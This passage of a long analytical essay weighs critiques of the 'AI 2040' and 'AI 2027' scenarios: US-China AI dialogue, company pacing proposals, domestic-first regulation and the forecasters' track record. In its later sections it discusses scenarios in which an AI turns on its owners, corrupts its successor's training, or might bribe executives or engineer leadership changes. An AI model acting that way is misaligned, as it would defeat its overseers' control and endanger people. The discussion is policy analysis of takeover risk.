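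Xi then visited Washington. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly in wording. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November" and called the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about machines that outperform the best human experts. The Chinese government said "in November" and called the technology AI, although the White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use the new term.

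The summit produced no binding limits and, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), no formal AI agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the incident channel or what each side would have to disclose. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Analysts cited in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) still thought the new working groups were important because they could help keep disputes from escalating.

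*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control. In September 2026, the US government looked at least as hard to persuade as China's, though Plan A takes American consent for granted.

Some commentators compared the new AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the test ban less than seven weeks later. This is a hopeful precedent, although they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. The AI channel has much less to build on, judging by Yuyuan Tantian's suggestions for the November talks. The two sides in those talks would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to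 report, how soon, what information to share and what to do if one of them failed to report.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and expected the governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

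It's unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might count, but on November 24, five days after they met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the column, wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring the talks closer to regulation.

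Shenzhen did lead to a statement about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. The agreement is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. A human who approves a thousand targets an hour is arguably involved in each decision, and neither side has offered to let the other monitor its compliance.

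### Paris and Geneva

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Such a declaration can spread good habits among the companies that sign it, but it can't do much about a race led by the United States and China if neither government takes part.

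Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, for 13 years. At a UN conference in Geneva on November 21, they agreed to start drafting rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text. Governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

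If the experts meet their deadline, the text will be ready about 15 years after the discussions began. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, about a year before that deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Geneva talks involve too many countries to be a good model for a deal between two governments, but they are a better guide to what happens when military powers find a technology useful and can't easily check whether others have given it up.

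### Companies ask for limits

AI companies are now asking for restraint much more openly than DuPont did before the ozone talks. More than 1,100 of their employees asked the American government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of July 28, 2026, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

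In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed requiring developers to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the proposed wait is short compared with Plan A. Delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 would take about 40 waits of 90 days.

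On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They proposed measuring ability by perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a model predicts the next word in a text. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

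Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. Arms negotiators had an easier measurement problem because inspectors can count missiles. If two American companies have trouble finding a measure they both trust, the American and Chinese governments will probably have more trouble agreeing on one.

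Companies also have an interest in which rules governments adopt. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge is plausible for rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't, but less plausible for a power to block the training of models on which Anthropic's business depends.

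Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress as of December 4. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers.

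### What anybody has to do so far

Few of these steps oblige a government or company to do anything.

| Step in 2026 | What it is | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks | Nothing, since there is no limit to break |
| Geneva process on autonomous weapons | Talks, with a mandate to draft rules | Nothing yet |
| Shenzhen statement on military AI | Declaration | No announced way to check or punish |
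| Paris Call | Declaration | Some embarrassment |
| Proposals by employees, Amodei and OpenAI | Proposals | Nothing |
| Three drafts in Congress | Proposals that would be enforceable in the United States if they became law | Nothing yet |
| American controls on chip sales to China | Enforceable commitment by one government | Legal penalties for American sellers |

The enforceable measure in this list restricts a rival, and the United States tightened it in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. This supports Friedman's doubts about what Washington would concede. Unlike Plan A, the measures the two governments have agreed on after three summits require few concessions and don't affect who is ahead.

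The record also counts against the strongest versions of that criticism. An American president who dismisses the danger still set up a dialogue on it within months, and set up a channel for warnings before the two countries had an AI crisis. New START suggests that governments can agree on inspections quickly if they have done so before. Even modest joint work on testing or reporting could therefore save time later, though New START's negotiators had two decades of practice and those working on Plan A would have about three years.

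The historical record better supports Kokotajlo's revised order of events, in which the United States regulates its own companies before making a deal with China. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Nixon gave up biological weapons more than two years before other governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In both cases the United States could go first because it stood to lose little even if no other country followed. Amodei's short waits might also meet that condition while the United States is ahead, but a ten-year delay would not unless China joined.

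## Do the scenarios expect too little cooperation instead?

The United States restricted CFCs and gave up biological weapons before other countries did, for its own reasons. Some critics of *AI 2040* think both the United States and China will soon have their own reasons to slow down AI, and that cooperation is therefore more likely than the scenario suggests.

The AI Futures Project paid one of these critics, Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to advise the team part-time for about a year. The project then invited him to publish his remaining objections when the scenario came out in July 2026. In his essay, *Selective Optimism*, Ngo discloses the payment and says the project did not review the text.

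### Trouble at home

Ngo starts from a claim by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts that the word "race" implies that whoever is ahead is winning. He also expects that, well before superintelligence, AI will disrupt politics inside both countries so badly that their leaders will become cautious about going further.

In the United States, Ngo expects a fight between the political parties. Republicans remember a decade of social media companies removing posts and fear that AI companies will do the same. Democrats fear the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk and Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir. In China, the conflict would be between the Communist Party and the population. AI could help the Party with surveillance and censorship, but it could also give ordinary people new ways to express discontent. Ngo thinks Chinese leaders care more about stability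 than American leaders do and plan further ahead, so they will probably prefer to go slowly.

Beijing has hurt its own companies before to keep control. It stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares in 2020, and it nearly shut down the private tutoring industry in 2021.

Ngo also argues that governments usually care more about domestic politics than about rivals abroad. Ngo points out that even at the height of the Cold War, civil rights and Vietnam divided the United States, and that the country competed hardest in space, which required little of most citizens. Vietnam is an odd example, since the United States fought there largely because of the Cold War. The country also built more than 30,000 nuclear warheads during these disputes, so domestic conflict did not prevent an arms race.

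The American elections of November 2026 were an early test of whether economic disruption from AI would make political leaders cautious. So far it has not done so in either party. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) say that AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the elections, and they think the disruption drove many people to vote. But the Trump administration sided with the industry, and Democratic leaders mostly avoided the subject.

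In Congress, the parties are less divided over AI than Ngo's account suggests. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) writes that the current AI bills attract little attention and are not very polarised, and thinks a bipartisan safety bill might pass in the next session. Most of the bills would require much less than a slowdown. The main exception is a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence.

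Even leaders who feared AI at home might restrict the wrong activity. Voters who lose their jobs or distrust chatbots will want limits on how companies use AI, but the race in the scenarios takes place inside laboratories, where AIs do research on better AIs. A government could ban AI from schools and hospitals without slowing that research. Each American party might also decide that the safest course is to keep friendly companies ahead.

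Caution would also have to appear in both countries. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and mutual racing 2. If trouble at home makes racing worth 1.5 points less to the American government but no less to Beijing, Washington prefers restraint whatever China does. Beijing still prefers to race, so China gets 4 and the United States gets 1. American leaders would have to stay calm while China pulled ahead.

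### Von Neumann and the bomb

Ngo thinks that people in AI safety are repeating a mistake by John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who argued for bombing the Soviet Union. Alexander called the logic of bombing sound. Ngo thinks it shows how abstract reasoning can persuade clever people that a conflict is inevitable when less theoretical people would find some way to live with each other.

The evidence about von Neumann is mostly second-hand. In February 1957, shortly after he died, *Life* magazine reported that he had said in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" His wife and daughter reportedly believed that he favoured such a war, which suggests that he discussed it in private. This is fairly good evidence of his opinion, but much weaker evidence that he derived it from game theory. Alexander also places the idea in 1947, before the Soviet Union had a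 bomb, whereas the reported remark dates from 1950, when it had one.

Some caution is sensible, because writers have claimed on thin evidence that other famous people supported preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war to prevent one, and that commentators mistook this for a wish to start one.

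Preventive war also appealed to people who weren't theorists. Time's *Background For War* reported that Americans kept talking about it even after President Truman had quieted official discussion. The Secretary of the Navy had suggested that the country consider such a war, and the Air Force had suspended a general over a similar proposal. This fits poorly with Ngo's view that intellectuals fall into this trap much more easily than ordinary citizens.

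He is right that the United States did not attack, and that a simple model leaves out most of the reasons. In mid-1947, for instance, the United States had only about 13 atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have marched into western Europe.

But the two countries still had an arms race, even though they avoided a war. If Kokotajlo is right that AIs are far more likely than nuclear weapons to turn on their owners, a repeat of that race would end badly even if no country attacked another. Von Neumann also wanted to respond to distrust by attacking, whereas *AI 2040* proposes responding to it by negotiating.

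### Forecasts that change what happens

Ngo complains more generally that describing a race can help cause one. He thinks *AI 2040* does this throughout, from its chart of the options to its insistence that the two governments must be able to verify everything. He criticizes the AI safety field for the same habit, including in its support for controls on chip exports to China.

Ngo had made a similar complaint a year earlier. In May 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* that a government that put winning the race first should at least try to win it. Ngo replied that this was a bizarre thing for someone worried about AI to write, and that people in AI safety commonly make this mistake.

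Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviets had only a handful, but the United States went on to build about a thousand, and the Soviet Union then built more to catch up.

AI companies have promoted the idea of a race too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the head of the data company Scale AI attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War". The idea of a race may also be a poor description of what China is doing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Still, the rivalry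 does not depend on these scenarios or advertisements, since Washington imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips for China well before them, in October 2022.

Other forecasts turn out wrong because they prompt people to prevent the disaster. In 2016 Stefan Schubert, a researcher who studies how people think about risks to humanity, described a "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to predict a disaster by assuming that people will not react to a danger they can see. One of his examples is the millennium bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates. Many people expected chaos on January 1, 2000, but programmers fixed most of the important systems in time. Schubert thinks forecasters make this mistake partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. They also tend to confuse a prediction, which is what they would bet on, with a warning about what will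 happen if nobody acts.

A forecast can defeat itself. Suppose a disaster has a 60 percent chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 10 percent chance if they act, and that they act only when forecasters put the risk above 50 percent. A forecast of 60 percent would make governments act, lowering the risk to 10 percent, while a forecast of 10 percent would lead them to do nothing, leaving the risk at 60 percent, so no single published number can be right. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions, which here means publishing both numbers and saying which applies if governments act and which if they don't.

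Schubert offers this only as one reason to think that forecasters may be too pessimistic. He does not claim that people always respond to danger in time, and he warns that optimistic forecasts can also defeat themselves by making people complacent. Readers of his post gave the Second World War, collapsed fisheries and climate change as counterexamples, since many people saw those dangers coming. Even the millennium bug is a doubtful success, because countries that spent much less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few problems. Measuring the bias would require a representative sample of past warnings, rather than just the famous ones.

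The AI Futures Project does not seem to have this problem badly. It gives the full-speed race at most even odds, so it thinks governments or companies will probably do something else. It also estimates how each of its plans would turn out if somebody tried it, and this kind of conditional forecast avoids the problem.

A story about an AI race makes two predictions that can have opposite effects. It predicts that racing leads to ruin, which gives both governments a reason to stop, and that the rival will race anyway, which gives them a reason to continue. Suppose both governments think a race has an even chance of ending in ruin. With the payoffs used earlier, each should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will. If both start by putting that chance at 40 percent, both hold back. A scenario that lowers it to 20 percent makes both race, and its prediction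 of a race comes true. But if the same scenario also raises their estimate of the risk of ruin to 70 percent, each needs only a 14 percent chance that the other will hold back, so at 20 percent both still do.

So the effect depends on what readers remember. Mowshowitz expects most people to know *AI 2040* only as a few sentences, beginning with the claims that the world should slow down AI and that America should make a deal with China to do it. If he is right, Ngo's criticism applies less to *AI 2040* than to *AI 2027*, which many people will remember as the story of a race that kills everyone.

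### "Land with a thud"

Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, answered Ngo that people already think and talk in terms of a race, especially in Washington. Mowshowitz, who reports this reply, says he has always hated the word "race" and fought it for years, but he agrees with Larsen. He thinks a scenario that did not admit how little the two countries trust each other would "land with a thud or worse", because most readers would dismiss it as unrealistic, and that it might also make the subject more partisan.

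This is a good reason to mention distrust, but Ngo could accept it and still object to centring the story on distrust. Governments can distrust each other and still share concerns. Before Trump and Xi met in September, PBS News' *As China and U.S. compete for AI dominance, both have shared concerns* (2026) described both countries as concerned about safety.

Mowshowitz also thinks that Ngo conflates two meanings of "race". One is the race already happening, in which Washington lets OpenAI and Anthropic go at full speed, tries to keep chips from China, and tends to dismiss any proposed restriction as a way of losing. The other is a planned national race, in which the government directs the whole country towards beating China. That is not happening, and Mowshowitz does not expect it soon. Ngo's Cold War examples mostly show that Americans resist this planned kind of race. The current race only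 requires the government to leave its companies alone, and domestic conflict could easily produce that by keeping Congress from passing anything.

Other readers complained that *AI 2040* underestimates American hostility to China. Mowshowitz takes such opposite complaints as a sign that *AI 2040* is doing something right, but the complaints show only that its position lies between those of its critics, and either side could still be correct.

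### Five people

*An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, April 2026), published three months before *AI 2040*, questions the common view that stopping dangerous AI is almost impossibly hard. Grace points out that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, all say that AI could be a huge danger. They are rich, powerful and clever, and Hassabis has been a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. If the four agreed to pause, Grace doubts that they would fail to persuade the other people they needed or to work out how to enforce the pause. They would also need China's leader to agree, and she asks why that would be so difficult. She accepts that they may have nothing he wants, but she does not think they have tried very hard to find out.

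The AI Futures Project guesses that the four chief executives understand the danger but carry on because each considers himself a lesser evil than Xi or the other chief executives. Anthropic has publicly made a version of this argument, saying that a good outcome depends partly on where the most capable systems are built first and that democracies should have that responsibility. Someone who believes this has a reason to stop only if China also stops.

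Events have partly supported Grace. Within five months of her essay, Amodei had called for a slowdown and the other three had backed him. But having few decision-makers makes coordination easy only if nobody can replace them.

People inside the companies can often replace a chief executive or put pressure on one. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Google's parent company owns it and could replace him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Investors and employees could put similar pressure on a chief executive who stopped work that they wanted to continue. They could also support one who stopped, and the request by 1,100 employees for tools to pace AI suggests that many would.

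If the four companies paused, Meta and several Chinese developers would keep going. If the best Chinese models are about eight months behind, China would catch up about eight months into an American pause, or later if Chinese companies depend on copying American work. The four might also need official permission to pause, since American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less.

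Grace's list also leaves out the American president. Xi would probably want access to chips or some assurance about how America would use its lead, and no company's chief executive can promise either. With the president included, six people might be enough to start a pause. Keeping it going would require control over everyone who might replace them, which Plan A tries to get by counting chips. Grace argues more convincingly that the leaders could easily start a pause than that it would last.

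### Starting at home

Ngo would rather build a deal on each country's existing laws. He thinks such a deal would last longer, and he fears that leaders could use a deal negotiated from the top to gain power over their own citizens.

Larsen took up the idea in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario came out. It credits Ngo and lists a "Domestic-first Plan A" among the options that might be as good as Plan A itself. The United States would regulate its own companies enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level, which Larsen says would take a long slowdown. If other countries did the same, a treaty might be unnecessary. Otherwise, the United States would move on to Plan A later. By August Kokotajlo had come to prefer this order. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered a first set of domestic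 proposals after less than a week's work.

| | Domestic law first | Deal first |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree at the start | Congress and the president | Both governments |
| What China can see before it signs | American companies already obeying limits | A promise |
| Main risk at the start | China catches up | Neither side signs, or each waits for the other |
| What remains if the deal breaks down | National laws and regulators | Possibly very little |

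The risk that China catches up grows with the length of the slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it isn't clear which country they would help. That is plausible for rules about testing and reporting, but the domestic-first plan involves a long slowdown, which is a much larger handicap. Like Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues answer that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less to copy or steal.

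Starting with domestic regulation seems worth considering, based on the project's own estimates. In the table that Hamamoto reproduces, the authors give domestic regulation without a deal an 8 to 25 percent chance of happening, compared with 3 to 15 percent for Plan A. Lifland thinks the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI is 25 percent in a race, 45 percent with domestic regulation and 72 percent with Plan A. At the midpoint of each range, Plan A adds 0.09 × 47, or about 4.2 percentage points, to the chance of avoiding a takeover compared with a race, and domestic regulation adds 0.165 × 20, or 3.3 points.

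If more than about a fifth of domestic slowdowns later turn into Plan A and gain its full benefit, starting at home contributes more. This calculation is rough because it uses the middle of five people's estimates as a forecast and leaves out any harm from starting late. Still, it shows that the choice depends largely on whether domestic regulation makes an international deal more likely.

Ngo and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their essays suggest. Ngo says the question of a race is still open, and the project now likes his order of events. Part of their remaining disagreement is about speed, since Ngo expects AI to improve more slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody conquered the world by winning a race to electricity or cars. A lead of a few months is therefore decisive only if AI improves very fast. A slower takeoff would also give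 domestic disruption more time to frighten politicians.

Their views lead to different expectations about the next few years.

| What happens | If domestic caution is stronger | If rivalry is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes more disruption at home | Governments slow the training of stronger models | Governments restrict some uses, and training continues |
| China makes enough advanced chips of its own | It still limits its strongest models | It uses the chips to catch up |
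| The United States slows down alone | China keeps to its own pace or slows too | China hurries to overtake |

China's behaviour so far is weak evidence of what it will do later, because Beijing could change its mind quickly. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* notes the Party's record of moving huge sums towards whatever it comes to see as a strategic opportunity. An American slowdown would be the most direct test, but the short waits that Amodei proposes might end before anyone could notice a change in China. Even if Chinese progress did slow, that might only be because Chinese companies had no new American models to copy.

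## Do the scenarios reflect the outlook of the people who write them?

Starting with American regulation would still mean persuading Congress to accept a long slowdown before China had promised anything. Many politicians would need to share a view of the danger that is now most common among a small circle of researchers and forecasters. Some critics think the scenario writers are so immersed in this circle that they expect everyone else to eventually agree with it.

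### Who comes round to what

Friedman bases the charge of an "awakening" theory of politics on the FAQ that accompanies *AI 2040*. Friedman reads it as suggesting that the Chinese Communist Party hasn't yet grasped how important superintelligence is and will change its policy once the stakes are clear. *AI 2040* also describes China as an actor in whose hands power would not concentrate by default. Friedman replies that this is true only of power over the global frontier of AI. AI could make the Party much more powerful at home, and the Party may care more about its power there.

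1a3orn thinks the authors believe they see the world correctly and so expect China's beliefs to converge on theirs. 1a3orn also says that *AI 2027* relied on a similar convergence and that its predictions were worse than 1a3orn's own, but gives no scores for either set of predictions.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post made the same point about American leaders. The reader thought the scenario assumed they would adopt the AI safety community's framework by 2028, including the idea that AI policy depends on relations with China. The reader said most politicians see the two as separate subjects. The reader added that if AI companies became unpopular enough, a candidate could promise a government takeover, which is much simpler to explain than a treaty.

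These criticisms combine several beliefs that people can hold separately. A leader might decide that AI will be enormously powerful without thinking it could escape its makers' control, or might believe both and still not want a deal.

*AI 2027* sets its chapter "China Wakes Up" in mid-2026, when the Party "is starting to feel the AGI". The General Secretary has always preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Party warn that China can no longer ignore the race. He starts merging the country's AI researchers into one collective. Chinese spies plan to steal the leading American model, and Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. The General Secretary now agrees with the authors that AI is important, but not that it is dangerous, and this makes the world less safe.

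| Turn in the story | What causes it | Do the characters come to share the authors' view? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: China starts a national AI push | Warnings from hawks about the race | About AI's importance, but not its danger |
| *AI 2027*, race ending: the committee keeps using Agent-4 | Fear of losing to China outweighs the safety staff's warnings | No |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: the committee shuts Agent-4 down | The same warnings | Largely |
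| *AI 2040*: the American president proposes a deal | Several alarming incidents, and the authors' premise that America chooses wisely | Yes |
| *AI 2040*: China accepts | Trouble at home, fear of losing control and fear of losing the race | Partly |
| *AI 2040*: Xi agrees to ban a research method in 2031 | Bargaining and threats | Not necessarily |
| *AI 2040*: voters and politicians keep to the plan in the 2030s | Advice from trusted AI forecasters | Yes |

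The last row supports the critics best. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes the hope that trustworthy AIs will persuade the public to accept the proposals by showing that these would work, and that rejecting them could lead to techno-feudalism, widespread poverty or sometimes doomsday. These are roughly the authors' own arguments. An impartial AI forecaster might instead find that the authors were wrong about something important, which would give voters a reason to drop part of the plan.

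Other passages count against the charge. The AI Futures Project thinks the heads of the leading AI companies already understand the danger and are carrying on anyway, so it doesn't believe that information is always enough to change what people do. In the 2031 dispute over AI that keeps learning on the job, Chinese regulators think it is fine and American regulators want to ban it. Xi accepts a ban on condition that the United States does too, though the Chinese regulators may still think they were right.

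Characters in *AI 2040* often disagree with its authors, but their disagreements rarely do lasting damage to the plan, and the outcome is still the cautious one its authors would have chosen. The charge that the scenario vindicates its authors therefore applies more strongly to how events turn out than to what the characters believe.

### A quarrel among people close to OpenAI?

The blogger SE Gyges reads *AI 2027* as the work of people who have left OpenAI but still think much as it does. Kokotajlo resigned over safety, but Gyges says someone can object to one part of OpenAI's thinking and keep most of the rest, such as its emphasis on computing power. Gyges argues that if computing power were always the main factor, the Chinese company DeepSeek would not be so prominent and everybody would be using Meta's Llama 4. Gyges thinks the disagreement over safety looks from outside like a dispute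 about small changes to OpenAI's bureaucracy, because the scenario's fictional company avoids disaster when its managers listen a little more to its safety staff.

Gyges also thinks the plot suits OpenAI. In the slowdown ending, the government makes other American companies sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which any leading company would welcome. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, while America's is safe in one, so making AI safe and beating China start to look like the same goal.

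Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Gyges took this as evidence that the scenario had failed to make the case for a pause. Another reader thought that getting a vice president to consider a pause at all was a success for a piece of writing, and noted that Washington had been preoccupied with competition with China for more than a decade.

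In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American company's AI helps to kill everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scenario resembles an OpenAI business plan. Kokotajlo also refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although he expected to lose his shares in the company as a result.

Gyges is more persuasive about what the scenario leaves out. Agent-4 might bribe executives, arrange a change of leadership or offer itself to another company on better terms. The plot instead focuses on how it could corrupt its successor's training. People who have worked on training AI systems would naturally think of that danger first, and might give less thought to how an AI could exploit office politics.

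### Why each side expects the other to change its mind

People usually have reason to expect that new evidence will bring others closer to their view. Suppose the scenario writers think there is an 80 percent chance that advanced AI will be hard to control, while Beijing puts it at 20 percent. A series of tests is due next year, and both sides agree that the results have a 90 percent chance of being alarming if AI is hard to control and a 30 percent chance if it isn't.

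| | Scenario writers | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate that AI is hard to control | 80% | 20% |
| Chance they give to alarming results | 78% | 42% |
| Estimate after alarming results | 92% | 43% |
| Estimate after reassuring results | 36% | 3% |

On average, the writers expect Beijing's estimate to rise from 20 to about 34 percent (0.78 × 43 + 0.22 × 3), and Beijing expects the writers' estimate to fall from 80 to about 60 percent. So each side can expect the other to move towards its view without being arrogant or unreasonable.

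However, 34 percent is far below 80. Beijing would need three independent alarming results in a row to reach 87 percent, and a fast takeoff might not leave time for three. Both sides also have to agree beforehand on what the tests mean.

Mowshowitz illustrates how hard persuasion can be with the journalist Timothy Lee, who found Plan A so implausible that he didn't know where to start. Lee described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't, and said each side finds it hard to believe the other is serious. Mowshowitz hopes he could persuade Lee given enough time, because Lee takes arguments seriously, but admits he hasn't found an argument that works on people who think this way. An actual superintelligence might persuade Lee quickly, but Plan A needs politicians to act before one exists, so they would have to be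 easier to convince than Lee.

### How good have the forecasts been?

Supporters reply that the authors have earned some confidence. Alexander writes of Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" between 2021 and 2025, and Mowshowitz calls *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far. If the authors keep being right about AI earlier than other people, they can reasonably expect others to catch up.

The technical predictions for 2025 were close but somewhat too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been very roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted, and they found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. They were grading their own predictions, but readers can check many of the individual numbers.

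| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, by mid-2025 | About 60 percent by early August 2025 |
| AI scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | About 75 percent in June 2025 |
| AI starts to automate coding in early 2026 | Coding agents took over quickly in early 2026, by Alexander's account |
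| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | Perhaps eight months, by 1a3orn's estimate that July |
| China begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026 | At least seven formidable Chinese developers in 2026, by the Center for a New American Security's count |

When the authors wrote, the best OSWorld score was 38 percent. They expected it to rise by 27 percentage points, and it rose by about 22, roughly four-fifths of what they expected. More recently, progress may have overtaken the scenario, if METR is right about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

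The political predictions have been less accurate. The most important one to come due, the merger of China's AI companies, doesn't appear to have happened. *AI 2027* also predicts that 10,000 people will protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. In March, a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew a couple of hundred people at most, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. This suggests that the movement was much smaller than *AI 2027* predicted, though it isn't a direct test, because the protest was in a different city and earlier in the year.

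Alexander credits *AI 2027* with foreseeing something like the government's fight with Anthropic over Fable. The programmer George Hotz suspects that such predictions come true because people believe them, and writes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026) that many aspects of *AI 2027* were "self fulfilling". A forecast is a less clean test of foresight if regulators have read it. But regulators' belief in a forecast can't raise benchmark scores, so this objection applies mainly to the political predictions.

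Kokotajlo's scenario from August 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, also did better on technology. The *AI 2027* team lists four successes, all of which Kokotajlo predicted more than a year before ChatGPT:

- models that work through a problem in steps before answering
- better results from giving models more computing power while they answer
- training runs that cost $100 million
- sweeping controls on exports of AI chips

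The fourth is an impressive political forecast, since the United States introduced such controls in October 2022. But the team says the 2021 scenario got many things wrong. For example, it described AI-driven propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened to a much smaller extent. A list of successes also doesn't give a success rate, which would require knowing how many predictions there were and how surprising each one was.

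Some of the authors have done well against other forecasters. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative when *AI 2027* came out, and Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest on AI. These results show skill at answering well-defined questions that resolve fairly soon. No takeoff has happened yet, so nobody has a comparable record of predicting how rival governments behave during one.

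The record therefore supports the team's technical forecasts much better than its account of how governments will respond. This fits the team's admission that it is weaker on politics.

### The authors and their reviewers

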